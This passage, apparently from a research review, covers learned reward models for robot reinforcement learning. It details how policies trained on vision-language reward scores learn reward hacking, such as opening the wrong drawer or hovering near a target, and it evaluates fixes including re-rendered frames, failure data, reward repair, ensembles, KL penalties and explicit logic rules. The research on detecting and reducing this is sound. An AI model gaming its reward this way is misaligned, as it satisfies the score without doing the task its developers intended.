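Stopping training early does not solve the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40. The gain in success grew from 1.1 points after 10 rounds to 8.4 after 40. Stopping after 10 rounds would have reduced the harm but given up most of the benefit.

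Luo and colleagues also trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer executions with outcome labels from the simulator. Training the second starting policy on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points. Wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave nearly the same results, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. The classifier works well here, but it needs labels and applies to only one task.

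The main repair, the re-rendered reward, needs no outcome labels. After each execution, the simulator restores the state at each of the eight scored frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and redraws the frames for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction named a different object, the new frames show the arm in the same place but the drawer closed again. The wrong-object failure no longer looks like progress, and its mean score falls from 0.61 to 0.19. The mean score for successes falls only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

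Three drawer runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had increased wrong-object stacks, success rose from 19% to 82% and those stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained on the re-rendered drawer reward had 10.8% wrong-object failures and 18.3% successes. Those trials came after the others, so a change in the set-up could explain part of the difference from the 24.2% under the original reward.

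A control confirms that moving the objects back is what matters. When the simulator redrew the final scene without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. In two of the three stacking runs with this control, the robot ended with only one success in 128 executions. The ordinary success check would therefore have exposed the problem on the stacking task, but not on the drawer task.

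A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering requires a simulator because it needs images of events that did not happen, such as the arm repeating the movement that pulled the upper drawer while that drawer stays in place. The repair therefore cannot be applied directly to training on real video, though a policy can still learn in simulation and then run on a robot, as in the hardware trials.

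The repair is also less useful because it needs a simulator, and a simulator that knows every drawer's position can usually compute true completion. The re-rendered reward was no better than that control. However, it only requires an engineer to identify the objects named in the instruction, rather than write a success test for every task. This could save considerable work across many tasks, but Luo and colleagues tested only two.

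Putting objects back in the re-rendered frames can also hide damage. If a robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the frames show the vase upright, and the score does not reflect the accident. The reward removes the incentive to move the wrong object but does not penalise moving it.

### Whether the failure is out of distribution

Luo and colleagues attribute the errors to poor grounding of the instruction. They tested this on 3,584 drawer executions by changing only the instruction that Robometer received.

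| Instruction | Mean score, middle drawer opened | Mean score, upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer clearly distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it gave higher scores to executions that opened the middle one. RoboReward made the same mistake, with mean grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

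These results make unfamiliar motion an unlikely explanation. Opening a drawer is common in training data, and the starting policy already opened the wrong one in 14% of executions. Training made this existing mistake more frequent, which did not require a strange movement that fooled the reward model.

A policy can stay close to its original behaviour and still learn the wrong task. Restricting exploration would not prevent this if the permitted behaviour already includes a failure that earns a high reward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues emphasise a different danger, in which exploration and accumulated errors lead the robot to act in ways unlike the training data.

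The pairing of video and instruction could still be unfamiliar, so the failure might qualify as out of distribution in that broader sense.

However, Robometer's training data did contain related examples. In half of its pairs of videos showing different tasks, both videos came from the same dataset, and some scenes contained several similar objects, such as a light and a dark tray. A complete lack of mismatched instructions therefore cannot explain the wrong-object failures, though few of these examples may have required telling one drawer from another.

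Tian and colleagues blame a lack of failures in the training data. That could be part of the cause here, but only failures of the right kind would help. Luo and colleagues recommend examples of the same action performed on another object in the scene. They did not retrain Robometer on such examples, so their preprint does not establish whether these would correct the error or whether the model would still fail to connect the words to the correct drawer.

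## Ways to reduce the damage, and how well they work

To limit the damage from these errors, researchers have added failures to the reward model's training data, updated the reward model while the policy trains, made the reward scores more conservative, and used the scores for purposes other than training.

Tests on recorded videos show whether a remedy improves the scores, but policy training provides stronger evidence because only training shows whether a policy can still find and exploit the remaining errors.

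| Remedy | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Failure examples in a VLM's prompt | Recorded videos of real robots |
| Failures in the reward model's training data | Policy training, mostly in simulation |
| Updating the reward while the policy trains | Policy training, mostly in simulation |
| Several reward models that check each other | Training of language models |
| A confidence threshold | 40 labelled executions |
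| A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour | Policy training in simulation |
| Using the score only to filter data | Policy training on a real robot |
| Using the score to call a person | Policy training in simulation and on a real robot |

### Showing failures to the reward model

The easiest way to give a VLM failure data is to put it in the prompt, which requires no training. Tian and colleagues tried this with GVL on the RoboArena videos. They began with short descriptions of common failures, such as grasping the right object but never releasing it. A language model had condensed these descriptions from the evaluators' comments. They then added videos of real failures, and finally dense labels, which give a reward for each moment of a failed execution.

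Text alone barely changed GVL's agreement with the human rankings. Adding video improved agreement by about 8% on picking and placing and on pushing and pulling, where failures such as a missed grasp are easy to see. It did not help with tool use. Dense labels improved agreement by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. In one video, the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included dense labels.

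The dense labels came mostly from GVL itself, because RoboArena gives only one score per execution. Tian and colleagues took pairs of executions in which an evaluator had preferred one, had GVL score each pair ten times, and kept a set of scores that put the pair in the evaluator's order. They used the worse execution and its scores as the example. This takes little human effort, but the check is weak because even if GVL ordered pairs at random, at least one of ten attempts would match the evaluator's order 99.9% of the time. The check also uses only the total reward, so a label may be placed at the wrong moment in the execution.

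GVL still made many mistakes with these examples. The best of the three reward models began at 0.62 agreement on tool use, and a gain of ten percentage points would still leave over a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The failure descriptions also came from the tasks in the test, so a developer would need similar material for each new task. The experiment did not train a policy on the improved scores, so it does not show whether they would resist reward hacking.

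Schroeder and colleagues tested how failure data affects trained policies. They removed the simulated executions with random actions from SOLE-R1's training data, kept the reversed videos, and repeated their reinforcement learning experiments with the same settings. Reward hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to hover near the target or line up the gripper without completing the next step, and the altered model scored this as progress. The hacking was usually less extreme than with GPT-5 or Gemini. They report the size of the effect only in a chart.

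The reversed videos stayed in the training data when the failed executions were removed, so this result is good evidence that reversed videos cannot replace executions in which the robot's actions fail. But the removed executions had precise progress labels from the simulator. Failed executions with rougher labels, which are easier to obtain for real robots, might protect less well.

An older method, *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tried to learn the different ways a task can fail. It started from a network trained on videos of people, which rarely show anyone failing at a simple task. It added several hundred robot videos per task, including failures, and sorted each task's failures into three groups by appearance. For each group, the network learned a failure prompt, a short set of numbers that it combines with the instruction to represent one way of failing.

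During training, a successful video has to match its own instruction better than it matches other instructions or the failure prompts. Let $v$ be the features of the video, $t$ those of its instruction, $t_j$ those of all the instructions in the training batch, and $f_k$ those of the three failure prompts. Training raises

$$\frac{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{v\cdot f_k/\tau}},$$

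where $\tau$ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose that $\tau=0.1$ and that a video's similarity is 0.8 to its own instruction, 0.2 to the only other instruction, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 to the failure prompts. Without the failure prompts, the fraction is 0.998 and the network has almost nothing left to learn. With them, it is 0.72, so training continues to separate the success from the failure it most resembles.

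In simulation, a robot used the resulting scores to choose among several action sequences by their predicted outcomes. It succeeded in 69% of attempts at four new tasks, compared with 39% using LIV, which Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the successful videos only. The two models differ in other ways, but removing the failures from Adapt2Reward's training also reduced success. Training on both failures from random exploration and near-successes worked better than training on either alone. This fits the concern that random failures do not resemble the mistakes of a half-trained policy.

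Yang and colleagues also trained policies on 68 simulated tasks, using robot videos from only 12 of them. Most of the policies matched or outperformed policies trained on hand-written rewards. Later reward models, such as Robometer and RoboReward, use much larger datasets and learn from comparisons or grades instead of failure prompts.

To get more failure data, Tian and colleagues ask companies and laboratories to release data on failures that already occur during debugging and routine operation, which would avoid causing dangerous ones on purpose. They also suggest using real failures to improve simulators, then using the simulators to generate more varied failures for training. Neither step guarantees coverage of the failures that a new policy will produce, so there is still reason to keep collecting data while the policy trains.

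### Updating the reward during training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected new human judgements as their policy changed. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method that needs no new judgements. A person supplies images of the goal, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from the states the current policy visits. The policy trains on the classifier's output, and the classifier updates as the policy changes.

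Continuing to train the reward model while the policy learns makes a false positive hard to exploit for long. If the policy starts opening the wrong drawer, images of the wrong drawer enter the training data as negatives and the reward for that behaviour falls, whereas a frozen reward model would keep rewarding it.

The difficulty is that a policy's successes also become negatives. Consider a simple classifier that trains on equal numbers of goal images and policy images. If a state makes up a share $g$ of the goal images and a share $q$ of the policy images, the best possible output for that state is

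$$\frac{g}{g+q}.$$

Suppose every goal image shows the middle drawer open, and the classifier treats all such images alike. Its output for a success is 0.99 when the policy succeeds 1% of the time and falls to 0.5 when the policy always succeeds. Failures that never appear among the goal images get an output of 0, so successes still receive a higher reward.

The ranking can break down if the policy's successes look different from the goal images. Suppose the policy leaves its gripper to the left of the handle, a position that appears in 2% of the goal images but 40% of the policy's. The classifier's output for these successes is $0.02/0.42\approx0.05$, so it penalises the policy for succeeding in a way that is rare in the goal images. VICE includes the policy's action probabilities in its classifier to counteract the fall in reward as success becomes common, but this correction doesn't add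 goal images of the underrepresented position.

Singh and colleagues later added human labels to this approach in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). As a real robot trains, a person labels some of the states that the classifier classifies as successful. The classifier then trains on the confirmed successes as positive examples and on the false positives as reliable negatives. The person has to keep labeling during training, but only selected states.

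People can also correct a learned reward before the agent trains on it. *Learning Human Objectives by Asking About Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called ReQueST, which uses a world model to generate imaginary trajectories and has a person label them. Some trajectories have a high predicted reward, so they are likely to include behavior that the reward model wrongly rates as good. Others have a low predicted reward, cause disagreement among a set of reward models, or differ from earlier queries. The reward model can therefore learn that spilling hot coffee is bad without a robot spilling any.

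Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated labels on image classification, two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game. For a robot, the method depends heavily on the accuracy of the world model. Guo and colleagues trained a world model on expert executions, and its videos often showed failures as successes. A person watching those videos would correctly label them as successes, and the reward model would learn nothing about the real failures.

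More recent work repairs an existing reward instead of learning one from the beginning. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep a hand-written reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The method, called preference-based reward repair (PBRR), repeats three steps:

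1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask which is better, an execution by this policy or one by a separate reference policy, such as an imitation of human behaviour.
3. Update the correction to agree with the answers.

If the policy has found a way to exploit the reward, the comparisons are likely to reveal it. The correction then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

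The first term is the usual loss for comparisons, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an execution. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original reward orders correctly, so the second term discourages changes where none are needed. $D^-$ contains the pairs it orders wrongly, and the third term discourages changes to the reward of the better execution in each of these pairs. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so the method can still recover if these assumptions are wrong.

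Suppose the original reward gives 0.90 for the right drawer and 0.95 for the wrong one. Raising the first reward or lowering the second by 0.2 would correct the order, but raising the first adds a penalty of $0.04\lambda_2$ to the loss, while lowering the second adds none. Lowering the reward of the overrated execution is usually better, because raising the reward of one success could leave the wrong drawer ahead of other successes that nobody compared.

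Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on four simulated problems: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Averaged over three seeds, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, on all four problems. After two updates, it led on three problems and tied on traffic. It also matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

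These results are promising, but none of the tasks involved robot manipulation, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. The original rewards were also written by hand, so the results do not show how well a correction would work on a VLM's scores. On the insulin task, training for longer on the finished reward eventually made the policy worse. A repaired reward can still fail when the policy moves beyond the behaviour covered by the comparisons, so freezing the reward again brings back part of the original problem.

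Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and error-free preferences of a particular kind, the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy. If the reference policy is sensible, this rules out a disastrous result, but the final policy may still not be good.

### Making the reward more cautious

Collecting more judgements costs money and time, so a developer might prefer to reduce the reward whenever the model seems unsure. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of separate reward models, and measure how much they disagree. If $\bar r$ is their mean score and $s$ the standard deviation, a cautious reward is

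$$r_{\text{cautious}}=\bar r-k\,s,$$

where a larger $k$ penalises disagreement more heavily. The table uses invented scores from five models, with $k=1$.

| Execution | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drawer | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Right drawer, unusual grasp | 0.90, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

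The penalty barely lowers the failure's reward but cuts the success's reward by a fifth. An ensemble can remove errors that its members make independently, such as an odd score for an arm posture that no demonstration contains, but not errors that they share. Models trained on the same data are likely to share many errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that in language-model training, ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, partly because their members make similar mistakes.

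Disagreement can also be a poor guide to which executions a person should judge. In two of the methods that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared with PBRR, people judged the pairs on which the reward models were most uncertain. One of these methods also learned a correction to the hand-written reward, but even with PBRR's loss it learned less efficiently than PBRR on three of the four problems. PBRR's comparisons of the current policy with a reference were more useful, probably because they can reveal errors even where the reward model is confident.

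Tian and colleagues discuss a broader version of this remedy, which is to collect bad robot data. They argue against relying on better uncertainty estimates instead, even if bad data is expensive to collect, because a developer who has only successes cannot easily calibrate the rate of false positives, which are failures by definition. The developer can choose a threshold that 95% of the successes pass, but cannot tell from the successes whether 1% or 60% of failures would pass too.

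A threshold can still help if labelled failures are available, as Guo and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 did for Qwen3-VL. Without it, the model's yes-or-no answers accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, so about a third of the accepted executions were failures. Guo and colleagues did not train another policy with those answers, so it is unknown how much the threshold helped the policy.

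Confidence gating applies a similar rule during an execution. The policy receives the learned reward only while the reward model's confidence is high, and otherwise gets no reward or a simpler one. This limits the influence of low-confidence scores, but it does not catch errors made with high confidence, such as Robometer's high scores for the wrong drawer.

Cautious scoring can also hide the rare early successes that a policy needs to learn from. An uncertainty penalty is especially large for new solutions, because the models' predictions are likely to differ most on the first successful use of an unfamiliar grasp. SOLE-R1's low scores for uncertain grasps involve the same trade-off.

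A stronger KL penalty restricts the policy instead of changing the reward. If the reward has a fixed range, the penalty protects fairly well against a failure that is extremely rare under the starting policy. But if two common outcomes receive the same score, the reweighting formula keeps their ratio at its starting value, however strong the penalty is. A policy that starts out opening the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one would keep doing so if the reward scored both the same.

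The usual KL penalty compares the actions of the trained policy and the reference policy in each situation, so it can be small even when the results differ greatly. For example, a slight change in the gripper's height may make it catch the upper handle instead of the middle one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalties based on the states that a policy visits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several of these penalties with the original hand-written rewards and kept the best one for each problem, but PBRR still outperformed them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a penalty works well only when the reference policy is already good, and in their experiments it was not.

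Penalising unfamiliar states would also do little to stop the robot from opening the wrong drawer, because the starting policy already opened it, so those states are familiar. The penalty would, however, discourage the robot from trying new ways of opening the right drawer.

### Using the score under less pressure

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using the score to filter training data instead of training the policy to maximise it. Guo and colleagues first had their policy attempt five kinds of task on a real robot, and people recorded which attempts succeeded. The policy then made many more attempts inside the world model, and Qwen3-VL classified each one as a success or a failure. The policy was trained to imitate only the successes, both real and simulated.

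| Training data | Success after one round | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Real and filtered imaginary successes | 74.4% | 86.8% |

The starting policy succeeded 46.0% of the time. Each average in the table covers 250 trials, 50 for each kind of task. Adding imaginary executions raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points after two rounds, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18 points. This is fairly strong evidence that an imperfect reward model can be useful as a filter. The gain also depends on the world model, and the interval does not include variation between training runs.

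The share of failures in the filtered data depends on how often successes and failures each pass the filter. If a policy succeeds 46% of the time, filtering by the direct yes-or-no answers would produce a training set with about 57% successes. A stricter filter that accepted half of the successes and 10% of the failures would produce a smaller training set, but 81% of it would be successes. Rejecting real successes is acceptable here because a world model can easily generate more attempts.

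Repeated filtering can compound errors in the score. Suppose an idealised policy copies its filtered data exactly, and the filter accepts 95% of wrong-object failures and 90% of successes. Each round then multiplies the ratio of these failures to successes by about 1.06. The ratio grows by 11% after two rounds and is almost nine times as large after 40. Filtering is therefore safest with only a few rounds and new human labels between them.

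Another option is to use the score only to decide when the robot needs help. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) does this with a frozen Robometer. As in the original DAgger, the policy learns from an expert's corrections, but the expert does not have to watch continuously, because the robot calls for help using a rule based on the progress score.

The rule looks for a sharp fall in progress or a long period without any. Let $\rho_n$ be the rank correlation between the score and time over the last $n$ steps, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the current score and its highest value in the last 75 steps. Li and colleagues call the expert if

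$$(\rho_{75}<-0.9\ \text{ and }\ \Delta\ge0.05)\quad\text{or}\quad\rho_{225}<0.$$

The first condition is meant to catch events such as a dropped object. Requiring a fall of at least 0.05 prevents small, steady changes from triggering it. The second condition is meant to catch a robot that keeps missing a grasp. Once the rule fires, the expert completes the rest of the attempt.

Li and colleagues first tested the rule on 150 recorded executions for each of four LIBERO tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger a call and the share of successes that do not. With settings chosen for each task, the rule's balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on all four tasks.

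The rule's task is easier than detecting setbacks in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, where Robometer did poorly. The rule only has to fire once at any point in a failed execution, and it can use a trend over many frames. A timeout set just beyond the longest successful execution would also achieve perfect accuracy if failures run to the time limit.

The rule's timing is therefore more informative. When Li and colleagues required a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90, the rule fired on average after 22% to 35% of the time limit, depending on the task. It usually fired earlier with both conditions than with either alone. The rule worked about equally well when RynnValue replaced Robometer on two tasks.

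Li and colleagues then tested whether the corrections improved policies. In simulation, where a stronger policy gave the corrections, success rose on all four tasks over three rounds. On a real robot, where a person gave the corrections, they compared Reward-DAgger with two methods that trigger a request for help when the policy seems uncertain or its situation looks risky.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
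|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put marker in cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Put bread in bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The last three columns show success rates after two rounds. Each rate is based on 20 trials. Across the tasks, Reward-DAgger averaged 64% and Diff-DAgger averaged 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that Reward-DAgger improves on the starting policy is somewhat stronger, because its success rate rose on every task.

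Li and colleagues also report that the other methods often interrupted successful attempts. To account for both success and interruptions, they divide the success rate of robot and expert together by $1+h$, where $h$ is the share of attempts with a call to the expert. Reward-DAgger usually scored highest on this measure on the real robot. But in those tests the expert did not finish the interrupted attempts. Instead, an annotator counted an interrupted attempt as a success if they judged that recovery was possible, which may make the combined system look better than it would be in use.

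A scoring error does less harm in this method than in reinforcement learning. A false alarm wastes the expert's time, and a missed failure loses one correction. Neither error makes the policy imitate a failed attempt, because only the expert's corrections enter the new training data.

The method can still miss failures that Robometer scores highly. When a robot opens the wrong drawer smoothly, the progress score will probably keep rising, so neither condition will trigger a call to the expert. The rule also reacts only after something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues note that repeated missed grasps may continue for several seconds before a call, and that a call after a spill may be too late to help.

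### Rewards that follow explicit rules

Some researchers would avoid learned rewards where possible and write down conditions that a computer can check. Tian and colleagues discuss Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions on how measurements change over time. Let $m_t$ be the opening of the middle drawer in millimetres and $u_t$ the distance that the upper drawer has been pulled out. A rule for the drawer task could be

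$$\Diamond\,(m_t\ge54)\;\wedge\;\Box\,(u_t\le20),$$

which means that the middle drawer must open at least 54 mm at some point and the upper drawer must never move more than 20 mm. The rule also provides a graded score,

$$\min\Big\{\max_t\,(m_t-54),\ \min_t\,(20-u_t)\Big\},$$

which is positive when the execution satisfies both conditions with room to spare. If the middle drawer opens 60 mm and the upper one moves 5 mm, the score is 6. If the middle drawer opens 60 mm but the upper one moves 40 mm, the score is −20. The success test in the drawer experiments would accept the second execution.

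Rules like this need no failure data, and a person can inspect them. Careful reading would reveal that the example wrongly accepts a drawer that opens and then rolls shut. Requiring the drawer to be open at the end would fix this. Finding the equivalent error in Robometer took thousands of executions with changed instructions.

However, a rule works well only if its conditions are well chosen and its measurements are accurate. The 1 mm limit in the drawer experiments, for example, was too strict to be useful. If a learned vision system estimates the drawer positions, training may lead the policy into situations where the estimate is wrong, such as when the robot's arm hides the upper drawer.

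Tian and colleagues accept that explicit rules are easier to debug and need less data, but point out that they have been hard to extend to varied, open environments. They mention early work that expresses such rules through the internal representations of pretrained models, which could cover things that are hard to measure directly. The logic would then be explicit, but the perception would still be learned, so the developer would still have to test it on failures.

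A rule can also check completion while a learned progress score guides the policy through potential-based shaping. This works for a drawer with a position sensor. It is much harder for folding a napkin without tearing it, because no simple sensor can check the result.
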